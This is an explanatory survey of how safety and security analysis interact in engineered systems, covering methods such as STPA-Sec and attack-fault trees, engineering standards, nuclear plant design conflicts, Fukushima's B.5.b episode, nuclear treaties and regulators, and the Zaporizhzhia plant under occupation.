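William Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec, the security extension of STPA, in 2013. It uses the same losses, control structure and unsafe control actions as STPA, but analysts also look for deliberate causes, using a list of prompts such as tampered feedback, manipulated control instructions and intentional congestion of a communication path. On Revolt, Torkildson and colleagues found that the speed command could arrive too late if someone jammed the Wi-Fi connection.

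In some cases the same remedy works for both kinds of cause. If the boat stops automatically after one second without a valid command, it is protected from both a weak signal and jamming. But this does not protect it against a forged command to keep going, so the boat also needs a way to check who sent each command. The automatic stop could also let someone with a jammer halt the boat in a shipping lane, so the analysts would have to return to the table and ask when stopping is unsafe.

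Young and Leveson wanted security analysts to spend less effort on listing threats and more on the weaknesses that let a threat cause a loss. This helps when nobody can estimate the probability of an attack, because analysts can find that a late command is dangerous without knowing who might delay it. But STPA-Sec can overlook attacks that do not affect control. For example, someone who copies the boat's cargo records causes a loss of information without affecting how the boat steers.

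To fill this gap, Torkildson and colleagues combined STPA-Sec with five other methods in turn and counted the additional threats that each revealed.

| Method added to STPA-Sec | Additional threats or vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|
| Data flow diagram, which traces where data enters, moves and is stored | 5 |
| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function | 2 |
| Attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into steps | 1 |
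| Business process model, which sets out the sequence of operations | 1 |
| Model of the people and services involved and their goals | 0 |

The data flow diagram did best mainly because it exposed missing encryption between components. Analysts focused on steering and speed can easily think encryption is irrelevant to control.

Torkildson and colleagues then did the security analysis first. With this order they noticed data links they might otherwise have missed, such as a 4G connection, and identified four kinds of communication that needed encryption. They concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks, but the evidence for this is modest because they did not report how many unsafe control actions each order produced. They also compared their results with their own 2018 analysis of the same boat, which used no data flow diagram, so the improvement could have come from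 the new order, the diagram or their greater familiarity with the boat. The study is still useful as a trial of STPA-Sec by people who did not invent it.

### Attack-fault trees

An attack-fault tree puts accidental failures and the steps of a deliberate attack in the same diagram. Suppose a pressure vessel bursts if the pressure rises too high and the relief valve does not open. The valve may stay closed because of rust or because an intruder has blocked it. An ordinary fault tree would include the rust, and an attack tree would include the intruder. The combined tree includes both and can specify that the intruder must enter the building before blocking the valve.

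Analysts can give each attack step a cost, a duration and a required level of skill, and then estimate how likely an attacker with a given budget is to succeed. But they have to combine the probabilities of alternative attacks differently from those of independent faults. If two independent faults have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one occurs is 28%. If an attacker has one attempt and can choose between methods with 10% and 20% chances of success, the attacker will choose the better method and succeed 20% of the time. Kolb and colleagues point out that fault trees normally use the first calculation and attack trees the second.

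Combining fault trees and attack trees does not automatically reveal conflicts between safety and security. The standard example in this field is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. To represent this conflict, a model must allow the same condition to prevent a burglary and cause people to be trapped. Basic fault and attack trees cannot do this. Attack-fault trees can, but in a way that Kolb and colleagues describe as somewhat artificial.

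### What the reviews found

Researchers have produced many methods of co-analysis but much less evidence on how well they work. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, a 2020 review, covers 68 methods.

Lisova and colleagues searched four databases for papers from 2012 to 2017 and found 13,711. They narrowed these to 351 by reading titles, to 69 by reading abstracts, and to 33 by reading in full. Eleven of the 33 dated from 2017, which suggests growing interest, and only one had appeared in a journal. They included only papers that described a complete method and evaluated it on a case study, so we can learn little from the review about how often researchers propose methods without trying them. At least one of the papers, from 2013, described work to certify a real railway system.

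Kolb and colleagues examined 14 formal models, which describe a system in a precise notation that software can often analyse. Only five could express all four relations between safety and security, and none introduced a new way to represent or measure the interaction. They found no large case studies of safety and security together, although such studies are common for each separately. The largest example of an attack-fault tree had 24 gates, the points where a tree combines events, while a fault tree for a nuclear plant can have thousands.

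One exception to the small examples was an oil pipeline, which Kolb and colleagues call medium-sized but realistic. In *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, Kriaa and colleagues used it to rank the risks of a safety failure, whether the cause was accidental or malicious. Researchers later also modelled a pipeline with attack-fault trees.

*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic review in ETH Zurich's research collection, covers 213 publications. It found a sharp rise in research and a greater variety of models in recent years. Researchers had studied the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse, so there is less work on problems like the automatic stop that a jammer could exploit. They had also focused on harmful interactions and done little analysis of how safety and security can help each other. These findings reflect what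 researchers chose to study and do not show that conflicts are more common than benefits in real plants.

Even the work on conflicts is limited. Sun and colleagues found only a few methods for industrial systems that specifically identify and resolve conflicts. They also found several others that were said to help but were not really designed for the purpose.

No review seems to have counted how many of these methods have been tested by independent users or used by engineers on working plants. The available evidence is mostly small examples by each method's inventors, plus a few cases that are more realistic. It shows that joint analysis can find dangers that separate analyses might miss, but not which method finds the most dangers or whether plants that use a joint method have fewer accidents or successful attacks.

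### Separate standards for the two professions

Most engineers work to standards, and safety and security still have separate ones. For industrial equipment, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508 on the safety of electronic systems and the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. IEC 61508 grades a safety function by how often it is allowed to fail, whereas IEC 62443 grades protection by the skill and resources of the attacker it should resist. Carmakers similarly use ISO 26262 for safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity.

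| Standard | What it requires about the other field |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | The hazard analysis must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, engineers should analyse the security threats. |
| IEC 62443 | Designers must separate safety equipment from other equipment on the network, or treat the whole zone as safety-related. Security measures must not impair essential functions unless a risk assessment supports them. |
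| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | The company must maintain effective communication between its safety and cybersecurity specialists. |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Analysts must rate the safety consequences of each threat, as well as its financial, operational and privacy consequences. The company must maintain communication with related disciplines. |

A company can meet these requirements by having two departments do separate analyses and exchange the results. This lets each profession use methods suited to its own problem, but if the exchange is poor or late, the departments may miss a danger that is visible only when the two analyses are combined. Lisova and colleagues argue that the later engineers discover an inconsistency, the more work they have to repeat.

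Some safety and security standards have moved closer together. IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in process plants such as refineries, has required a security risk assessment of those systems since its 2016 edition. That edition was published a year before the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh. But Lisova and colleagues attribute the slow pace of change in practice to strict certification and standardisation requirements. In a thesis on industrial control systems, Bhosale (2026) reports that risk management still treats safety and security separately and depends on slow manual assessments.

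The standards also give limited help when the two departments disagree. IEC 62443 puts essential functions, including safety functions, ahead of a security measure unless a risk assessment justifies the measure. The two car standards require the specialists to communicate but leave the manufacturer to decide whose requirement takes priority.

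## Settling conflicts between safety measures and security measures

Where engineering standards leave open whether safety or security takes priority, the people who run a plant have to decide. Often the two don't conflict, because one measure serves both purposes.

### Measures that serve both

A reactor's containment, the thick shell of steel and concrete around it, can serve both safety and security. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), a report by the association of western European nuclear regulators, describes a well-designed containment as a barrier against both debris thrown by a tornado and an airliner deliberately flown into the building.

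Duplicate safety equipment, such as a pair of pumps, works better as a safeguard when each unit is in a separate room with controlled access. A fire or flood in one room then leaves the other pump running, and an employee who wants to wreck both pumps needs access to both rooms.

Access control also keeps unqualified staff away from delicate equipment and radiation. In an emergency, entry records help managers confirm that everyone has left. The IAEA's safety experts also cite passive systems, such as a tank that empties by gravity, because they leave operators fewer chances to make a mistake and may leave attackers less to tamper with. Protection against human error also helps against insiders. For example, an interlock that stops a tired operator from opening the wrong valve will also stop a malicious one who doesn't know how to bypass it.

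Maintenance can interrupt security measures. Electricians who cut the power to a room before working on a pump may also switch off the room's security cameras, so the plant might need to post a guard there until they finish.

### Where the two conflict

A steel door that delays an attacker by six minutes may delay a firefighter just as long. In a 2010 report, the IAEA's safety experts warned that barriers could keep out the fire brigade or block evacuation routes. Removing the barriers also creates a risk, because an attacker could get in through the same routes that let staff enter or leave quickly.

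Armed guards can also interfere with reactor safety. Their firing positions may face equipment that keeps the reactor safe, or the path staff take to reach it. A layout that funnels attackers towards the guards may also slow engineers. During an attack, guards may close off areas that operators need to enter to keep the reactor cool.

Some conflicts develop slowly. Heavy concrete around a pump protects it from explosives but makes it harder to inspect and maintain, so faults may go unnoticed for longer.

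An accident can weaken security too. *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Nuclear Security* (Takeda, 2013), a policy letter from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, reports that unidentified people were working at Fukushima Daiichi early in the emergency. A plant that urgently needs hundreds of extra workers can't easily check all of them.

### The recommended procedure

The IAEA's safety experts want safety and security specialists to work together from the first design of a nuclear plant until it closes. Both groups should review every proposed change to the design, layout or procedures before the operator approves it. They should first look for a solution that satisfies both safety and security, which the experts think is possible in many cases. If they can't find one, the operator should choose the option with the lowest overall risk to the public.

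WENRA recommends that each operator also have an independent oversight process that can identify and resolve conflicts. Staff should be able to suggest practical alternatives to measures that affect their work. One simple remedy is to give an electrically controlled door a mechanical backup, so that it still works when the power fails.

The IAEA's experts recommend a single management chain for safety and security, especially in an emergency. Police or soldiers who come to help should consult the operator before acting on the site. Some situations leave no time for this, so planners should identify them in advance and write procedures for them. Joint exercises can then test the arrangements, for example with a mock attack in which intruders try to cause an accident.

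This procedure is advisory, and countries do not follow a common model. The IAEA publication *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* summarises a 2018 meeting of more than 120 participants from 64 states. They shared the aim of coordinating safety and security but did not agree on how, and some states intended to keep their existing arrangements.

### A barrier that helps against attacks and hinders firefighters

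Choosing the option with the lowest total risk requires some estimate of how often attacks occur. Suppose a plant wants to put a heavy security barrier across the corridor to its cooling pumps, where a serious fire starts once in 1,000 years on average. The barrier would delay the fire brigade, raising the share of these fires that release radioactive material from 2% to 5%. That would add 30 releases per million years (1,000 fires × 3%).

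The barrier would also reduce an attack's chance of success from 50% to 10%, preventing 40 releases for every 100 attacks. It lowers the total risk only if it prevents more than 30 releases per million years, which requires more than 75 attacks in that time (30 ÷ 0.4), or about one every 13,000 years.

The decision depends on the attack rate, which is the number that plant operators know least about. Engineers can time the fire brigade in drills, but they have no comparable test for how often attacks will occur. The world's power reactors have together operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the break-even rate, one or two attacks would have occurred in that time, which is far too few to show whether a particular plant's rate is above or below break-even. The rate also varies between countries and can change within months.

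The calculation also assumes that a fire and an attack cause equally serious releases. If an attack would cause ten times as much harm, the barrier is worth having at one-tenth of the attack rate.

A better design can make the uncertain attack rate less important. Suppose firefighters could open the barrier with a key from the control room. Then 2.5% of fires would lead to a release, and 15% of attacks would succeed, because the attackers might get the key. The redesigned barrier would lower the total risk if there were more than about 14 attacks per million years.

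| Attacks per million years | Releases without a barrier | Releases with the original barrier | Releases with the redesigned barrier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25 | 51 | 26.5 |
| 75 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 36.25 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 150 | 175 |

On these figures, the redesigned barrier is a good choice for a plant that can't estimate the attack rate, because it is nearly as good as no barrier if attacks are very rare and nearly as good as the original barrier if they are common.

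An operator may not be free to leave out a security barrier, even if it could make a fire more dangerous. The state's design basis threat defines the attackers a plant must be ready for. If it includes attackers whom only a barrier would stop, the operator has to install one and can only choose the type that would do the least harm in a fire.

### The cockpit door on Germanwings Flight 9525

Aviation regulators faced a similar choice over cockpit doors. After the September 2001 hijackings, they required doors that resist force and stay locked in flight. But a pilot might faint while alone, so on an Airbus A320 the crew outside can enter an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay. A hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so the pilot inside can use a switch to keep the door locked.

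On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to come in and then tried to break down the door, but he could not, because regulators had strengthened cockpit doors to stop attackers in the cabin. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The crash was an attack because Lubitz, an insider, intended the harm.

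Three days later, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members, including at least one pilot, in the cockpit at all times. Airlines in the United States already did this. When one pilot left, a flight attendant usually came in until the pilot returned.

In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. In 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the two-person rule along with other airlines in its group. They argued that the rule had not made flights safer and that it kept the cockpit door open more often and for longer, which could help a hijacker. A flight attendant might also be unable to stop a determined pilot. European rules adopted in 2018 focused on the pilots, requiring a psychological assessment before they start work at an airline and access to a support programme.

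The French investigators did not recommend changing the lock. That seems right, because a hijacker who had captured the captain could also use any method that let the captain override the person inside the cockpit. The crash shows that the door can lead to deaths, but nobody can count the hijackings it has prevented. Preventing one attack on the scale of September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would save many times the number of lives lost on Flight 9525.

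### Sharing failures and protecting weaknesses

Openness about safety can also conflict with secrecy about security, so the IAEA's safety experts accept exceptions to both. The public may need some general facts about security, and operators may have to restrict a safety report that reveals a weakness.

WENRA gives the number of guards, their response times and the attacks they prepare for as examples of confidential information. It also points out that security staff need to learn from incidents at other plants. Restricting information to a small group can work if the group includes everyone who needs it, but one set of American security measures did not reach the operator of Fukushima Daiichi.

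### What Japan knew about the B.5.b measures

In February 2002, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered reactor operators to strengthen their security. Section B.5.b of the order required them to prepare for an explosion or fire, such as one caused by an airliner crash, that destroyed a large part of a plant. Operators had to be able to keep the reactor and its pool of used fuel cool with whatever equipment remained. They acquired portable pumps and wrote instructions for running some cooling systems by hand, without electricity. The NRC kept the details confidential.

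By most accounts, the NRC briefed visiting officials from Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), about the measures in 2006 and 2008, though it is less clear how much detail it gave them. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) criticises NISA for not passing the measures on to the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It concludes that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had done so and TEPCO had adopted them.

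TEPCO says it did not know about the B.5.b measures. The title of its Japanese document, *B.5.ｂはどうしたら知り得たか？* (2012), means "How could we have known about B.5.b?" The English title, *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012), is a mistranslation that suggests the company did know. TEPCO says the measures were not public because they concerned terrorism, but that a more attentive company might have noticed signs of them.

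Several of those signs were in public documents. In 2006 the National Research Council recommended water sprays that could cool used fuel even if the pool or the building above it was severely damaged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website carried parts of a study that compared power failures with and without the B.5.b measures. In April 2008 the US government's official journal published a proposed rule on the loss of large areas of a plant. European electricity companies had considered portable equipment in their requirements for new reactors as early as April 2001, five months before the attacks that led to B.5.b. TEPCO could therefore have found the basic idea in a safety document.

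Takeda writes that those concerned in Japan knew about stronger measures abroad, including B.5.b, but were slow to act. Judging by the other evidence, this describes NISA better than TEPCO.

### Whether the measures would have helped

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 left Fukushima Daiichi's operators in the situation B.5.b was meant for, with the power gone and much of the plant damaged. But it also washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, covered the site in debris and carried off manhole covers, leaving open holes. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that these conditions hindered the use of fire engines to pump in water. Portable pumps would have helped only if TEPCO had stored them out of the water's reach and workers could have moved them across the site.

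The time available before core damage differed greatly between the reactors. According to TEPCO's analysis, which the commission reproduced, damage to the core of Unit 1 began about three hours after the tsunami, and workers started pumping in fresh water about 11 hours after the damage began. Core damage began about 43 hours after the tsunami at Unit 3 and about 76 hours after it at Unit 2. Extra pumps, batteries and practised instructions would probably have helped most at Units 2 and 3. At Unit 1, the best hope was to restore an emergency cooling system quickly, but TEPCO had no manual or training for operating it in these conditions.

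TEPCO cites an American study that found the B.5.b measures would have helped in a power failure caused by an earthquake. The study supports the commission's conclusion that the accident may have been preventable, but it does not show that the equipment would have survived this tsunami. In July 2011 an NRC task force found a similar gap in the United States and recommended that operators protect their B.5.b equipment from earthquakes and floods and have enough for several reactors at once.

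Secrecy was only one obstacle. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching site level could cut off all power. NISA had told operators that they need not consider a complete power failure because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* (2012) reports that in October 2012 TEPCO acknowledged for the first time that it could have avoided the crisis. More openness about B.5.b would have given TEPCO a ready-made plan, but the company had already failed to act on the warnings it had.

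Regulators can often share a remedy without revealing the attack that prompted it. Advice to keep a portable pump on high ground would have revealed very little to a terrorist. In March 2012 the NRC issued the country's 104 operating reactors its first requirements based on the lessons of Fukushima. One order required them to prepare for natural disasters that cut off power to every reactor on a site. The order took much the same approach as B.5.b, but it was a safety measure that the NRC could publish.

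The investigations into Fukushima also created a security problem. Takeda reports that an advisory committee of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission was concerned about the spread of information on how nuclear plants work and where they are vulnerable. Anyone could now read that losing generators and seawater pumps had led to meltdowns. The committee recommended better protection for equipment outside the reactors, which would make this knowledge less useful to an attacker.

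## Dividing responsibility in nuclear power

The company that runs a nuclear plant must prevent accidents and guard against attacks, and its government is ultimately responsible for both. But the treaties, guidance, regulators and professions for safety and security developed separately because governments took up the two problems at different times and for different reasons.

### Safety law after Chernobyl

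The states that founded the IAEA tasked it with developing safety standards but did not agree on a nuclear safety treaty. According to the IAEA's advisory groups, governments generally considered safety a national matter until April 1986, when the accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after a Swedish power plant detected the fallout.

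Within months of the Chernobyl accident, states adopted a convention on warning other countries of an accident and another on helping a country that has had one. A convention on power plants and another on spent fuel and radioactive waste followed in the 1990s. The later two rely largely on peer pressure. Governments report on their own plants or waste and meet every few years to question each other's reports.

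After Fukushima, the parties to the convention on power plants left its text unchanged but adopted the Vienna Declaration of 2015. It calls on them to design new plants so that an accident would not cause early or large releases of radioactive material. It also calls on them to reassess existing plants regularly and make reasonably practicable improvements in good time.

### Security law and the fear of a stolen bomb

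Nuclear security law began with the fear that someone might steal the material for a nuclear weapon. Governments guarded plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the start, but they kept their arrangements confidential and seldom discussed them with each other. In March 1972, the IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection, such as guards, barriers and alarms. An updated version in 1975 covered only the theft and recovery of nuclear material, not sabotage.

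The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states first signed in 1980, was similarly narrow. It set out duties for protecting international shipments. It also established the need to protect material in domestic use or storage, but not how to do so. Its definition of nuclear material, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026), covers plutonium and uranium but not caesium sources like the one that killed four people in Goiânia.

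An increase in trafficking in the 1990s showed that the convention was too weak, and the attacks of September 2001 made the problem more urgent. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council required all states to maintain border controls and policing to combat trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related materials. The following year, states adopted a convention against nuclear terrorism, which also covers other radioactive material. They also amended the physical protection convention to cover nuclear facilities and material within a country.

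| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Field |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Physical protection of nuclear material | 1979 | 1987 | Security |
| Early notification of an accident | 1986 | 1986 | Safety |
| Assistance after an accident | 1986 | 1987 | Safety |
| Nuclear safety (power plants) | 1994 | 1996 | Safety |
| Spent fuel and radioactive waste | 1997 | 2001 | Safety |
| Nuclear terrorism | 2005 | 2007 | Security |
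| Amendment on physical protection | 2005 | 2016 | Security |

The amendment took 11 years to enter into force because two-thirds of the convention's parties had to accept it. By September 2021, the original convention had 160 parties and the amendment had 123. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records that Liberia ratified the amendment in September 2024 and Mongolia ratified it in April 2025. Countries that have joined only the original convention have no duty under it to protect a reactor from sabotage.

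The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources covers both accidents and attacks. It is not legally binding, but 153 states had made a political commitment to it by June 2025. A single code makes sense for a hospital's radiation source, since the same small object can injure a careless technician or attract a thief.

### Two series from one department

The IAEA has a single Department of Nuclear Safety and Security but publishes its advice in two series. The Safety Standards Series is based on a task in the agency's founding statute, while the Nuclear Security Series dates only from 2006. Each has a short text of fundamentals at the top, then requirements (for safety) or recommendations (for security), then more detailed guides. Both are voluntary, though the agency expects governments to base national rules on them.

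| | Safety standards | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | Five, for nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport and emergencies | One |
| Body above the committees | Commission on Safety Standards | None |
| Who approves the second level | Board of Governors | Deputy director general who heads the department |

In November 2025 the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states, approved new safety requirements for transporting radioactive material, according to the *RSS Summary Meeting Report* (2025) from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body. A security text at the same level does not need the board's approval. In the security series, the board approves only the fundamentals text. Its approval gives the safety requirements more political weight, because governments have formally agreed to them.

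The IAEA's advisory groups observe that more effort goes into the safety standards than into the security guidance, although they consider the two equally valuable. The security programme also depends on contributions from outside the agency's regular budget. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits, held between 2010 and 2016, led to more money and a higher status for the agency's security office.

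In April 2009 a joint task force of security advisers and members of the safety commission considered bringing the two series closer together. It proposed merging them in the long term under a "Commission on Safety and Security Standards". In 2023 the advisory groups reported that this had not happened. They thought a common process would probably work better and use fewer resources.

One obstacle to merging the two sets of fundamentals is that the safety ones are general principles, while the security ones list what a national security system should contain. The advisory groups concede that a merged text would still need this list in some form. Members of the security committee have since agreed, at a 2025 meeting summarised in WNTI's *Chair’s report* (2025), that they favour keeping the two frameworks separate but coordinated.

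That coordination is increasing. The security committee now reviews draft safety standards that affect security, and the IAEA is preparing its first joint guide, which covers managing the interface between the two fields. But IAEA publications still define security differently. *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) uses the older list that ends in "other malicious acts", two years after the agency's glossary adopted the newer wording.

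### One regulator or two

A regulator licenses nuclear plants, inspects them and can order operators to correct faults. In their 2023 report, the IAEA's advisory groups name Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries where one organisation regulates safety, security and safeguards. Australia and France have one regulator for safety and another for security and the control of nuclear material. Some countries instead have one body for nuclear material and another for other radioactive sources. Most countries without nuclear power have a single regulator.

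In January 2025, France merged its nuclear safety regulator, ASN, with most of IRSN, the institute that had provided ASN with research and technical advice, to form ASNR. Responsibility for safety and security remains divided, because the ministry responsible for energy still oversees the protection of civil nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage.

A single regulator can settle conflicts between safety and security internally. Suppose a safety inspector wants a second exit from a pump room, but a security inspector wants only one door. If they work for the same organisation, a shared manager can decide before either sends an order to the plant. If they work for different organisations, the operator may receive both orders and have to bring the regulators together. The advisory groups think having safety and security staff in one organisation may make coordination easier, and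 they report that some regulators responsible for both fields have begun to align their work.

The case for separate safety and security regulators is that the two fields work differently. Security regulators depend on other agencies to assess threats, and they usually write more prescriptive rules. A separate security body can handle secret intelligence while the safety regulator remains open to the public. Its small staff also does not have to compete with a much larger group of engineers for money and attention. But a security regulator inside a ministry may be less independent, especially if the same ministry is responsible for the country's energy supply.

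Even a single regulator has to work with the police, intelligence agencies and customs. The advisory groups consider it unrealistic to give a regulator its own law enforcement.

There seems to be no study showing that either arrangement leads to fewer accidents or successful attacks. Both kinds of event are rare, and countries differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison. The advisory groups report that more countries are setting up single regulators, but this reflects what governments prefer and doesn't show that single regulators work better. The approaches countries described at the IAEA's 2018 meeting on the subject varied with their legal systems and the kind and scale of their nuclear activities.

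American experience with the B.5.b measures suggests that a single regulator is not enough. The NRC regulates both safety and security, but its task force did not recommend protecting the B.5.b equipment from earthquakes and floods until after Fukushima.

The IAEA's safety requirements call for governments to provide for the interface between safety and security, whether they have one regulator or several. The agency's review missions have found that regulators understand this task differently. The IAEA's 2024 report advises regulators to check that operators identify where safety and security measures affect each other, analyse the effects, and choose solutions that meet both sets of requirements. Comparing how often regulators issue conflicting orders, and how long they take to resolve them, would be more feasible than comparing accidents and attacks.

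### Engineers, guards and two cultures

Safety departments mainly employ engineers, physicists and radiation specialists. Security managers often come from the police or the armed forces, although security departments also need computer specialists as digital controls spread. These different backgrounds encourage engineers, for example, to discuss faults openly and security officers to keep weaknesses confidential.

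After Chernobyl, the IAEA's safety advisers introduced the term "safety culture" for the attitudes in an organisation that give safety the attention it deserves. "Security culture" came later, and the 2005 amendment on physical protection requires organisations to give it due priority. The advisory groups think that separate cultures were useful while governments were strengthening security, but now want them closely coordinated. They point out that both depend on staff who question what they see and report problems.

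Guards need to be able to report problems too. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes a guard at the Nevada National Security Site who in 2017 reported sexual harassment, an assault during training and reprisals for speaking out. The paper treats this as a failure of security culture, because guards who cannot trust each other cannot work together against an attacker.

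Security also depends on the engineers. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the person, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left the country to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium increased surveillance and extended its rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive work. Under such a rule, an engineer checking a pump also watches a colleague and may notice a suspicious act that a guard at the gate could not see.

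Joint training is one way to prepare staff for this overlap. Laercio Vinhas, who chaired the IAEA's security advisory group, said in 2019 that combined training and exercises might be needed (World Nuclear News, *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*, 2019). He was reporting on the agency's 2018 meeting, where participants also suggested promoting awareness of how safety and security interact, particularly in countries where the two cultures remain separate.

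### Where the operator's duty ends

The operator of a nuclear plant has to protect it against both accidents and attacks, but only up to a certain severity. If an accident is too severe for the plant's defences, the operator's staff still try to cool the reactor while public authorities organise the response outside the site. If an attack exceeds the design basis threat, the state may have to send forces to defend the plant itself.

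Under a US rule dating from 1967, operators do not have to design a nuclear plant to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The government adopted the rule after an objector argued that the planned Turkey Point reactors in Florida should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. Without such a limit, a company might have to provide its own air defences.

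Countries also differ in who deals with attackers below this limit. American operators have to resist them with private armed guards, while British and French operators rely on public forces for armed defence. Britain has a specialised police force for civil nuclear sites, and France stations military police at its nuclear power plants.

All these arrangements assume that the state responsible for defending a plant also controls it. In Ukraine this assumption failed.

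### The Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest nuclear power plant in Europe. Russian forces captured it in March 2022. Under Ukrainian law it still belongs to the state company Energoatom, but Russia has put its own state nuclear company, Rosatom, in charge. Ukraine's regulator can no longer inspect the plant, so it makes little difference there whether a country has one regulator for both safety and security or two separate ones.

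All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. In 2026, fighting damaged the power supply several times. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *بعد هجمات بمسيّرات.. الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تسعى لهدنة جديدة* reports that drone strikes on a neighbouring coal and gas power station in September damaged transformers that the nuclear plant needed for outside power. Another strike disabled a radiation monitoring station.

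A later report, Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تعلن نجاح صيانة للبنية التحتية للكهرباء بمحطة "زابوريجيا"*, says the plant had only one outside power line left and that its stocks of diesel for the emergency generators had fallen. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Ζαπορίζια* (2026) reports that strikes cut the plant off from the grid in late November and that the generators had to power the cooling systems.

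Military action caused this emergency, but the plant's staff faced a loss of outside power, which safety engineers have long prepared for. The staff could start the generators without knowing who had fired on the power line. However, bringing in more fuel and repairing the line safely depended on the two armies.

Early in the war, the IAEA set out seven conditions for nuclear safety and security in an armed conflict, which it calls the Seven Pillars. Novyny.LIVE's *Zaporizhzhia NPP violates almost all nuclear safety pillars* lists their subjects, which include the following needs of a plant:

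- physical integrity
- working equipment
- staff free from pressure
- a reliable power supply
- continuous logistics
- radiation monitoring
- working communications

The pillars do not separate safety from security. For example, the third pillar requires that staff be able to carry out "their safety and security duties" and make decisions without undue pressure, according to an IAEA statement on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service.

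The IAEA applied this approach to violence against the plant's staff in July 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) quotes the agency's view that the reported killing was an attack on the plant and its management, "seriously threatening nuclear safety". Under the usual division, security staff and the police handle a killing, but a plant that loses its chief engineer also loses knowledge it may need in an accident. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *An employee of the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant was killed* that a drone killed another employee several days after a similar death.

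The pillars describe what a plant needs without assigning blame for damage. IAEA staff, stationed at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022, can therefore report that a power line is down before anyone knows whether a shell, a drone or a technical fault was responsible. This probably helps the agency negotiate with both Russia and Ukraine. It has arranged at least eight local ceasefires for repairs. World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) describes the seventh, in September 2026, as covering both mine clearance and work on the power supply.

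The agency cannot enforce the pillars. After two years at the plant, it reported that all seven had been "fully or partially compromised", according to Ukrinform's *IAEA’s report highlights Russia’s military presence at Zaporizhzhia NPP*. The agency also said its staff's presence had helped reduce the risk of an accident, which is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Its access is also incomplete. ReliefWeb reports that security restrictions had kept IAEA teams out of one damaged area for several years.

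After an early mission to the Zaporizhzhia plant, the IAEA called for a "nuclear safety and security protection zone" around it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA publishes report on ZNPP visit*. Russia and Ukraine did not agree on one. In 2023 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, set out five narrower principles, including a ban on attacks from or against the plant. Grossi reminded the IAEA's board in early 2026 that the third principle calls for all efforts to keep outside power available and secure.

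The nuclear treaties give little guidance on responsibility for military attacks. The safety conventions deal with accidents and the operation of plants, while the amended convention on physical protection leaves the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict to the law of war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations but allows exceptions. Military attacks, which neither operators nor nuclear regulators can control, therefore fall mainly under law that neither of them administers.

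### Revising the security guidance

The IAEA's current recommendations on physical protection date from 2011 and were not written for a long military occupation. The agency is revising them, along with its security fundamentals and its recommendations on radioactive sources and on material outside regulatory control. It held eight expert meetings on the four texts in the first half of 2025 and planned more for that August and October. The 2011 text was still in use in April 2026, when it was on the programme of a school run jointly by the agency and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP, 2026).

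The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the new text to recommend national or plant-level programmes against insiders, with regular reviews. It notes that insiders took part in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. It also argues that security planners can no longer plan only for terrorists, although attacks by states have traditionally been outside the IAEA's remit.

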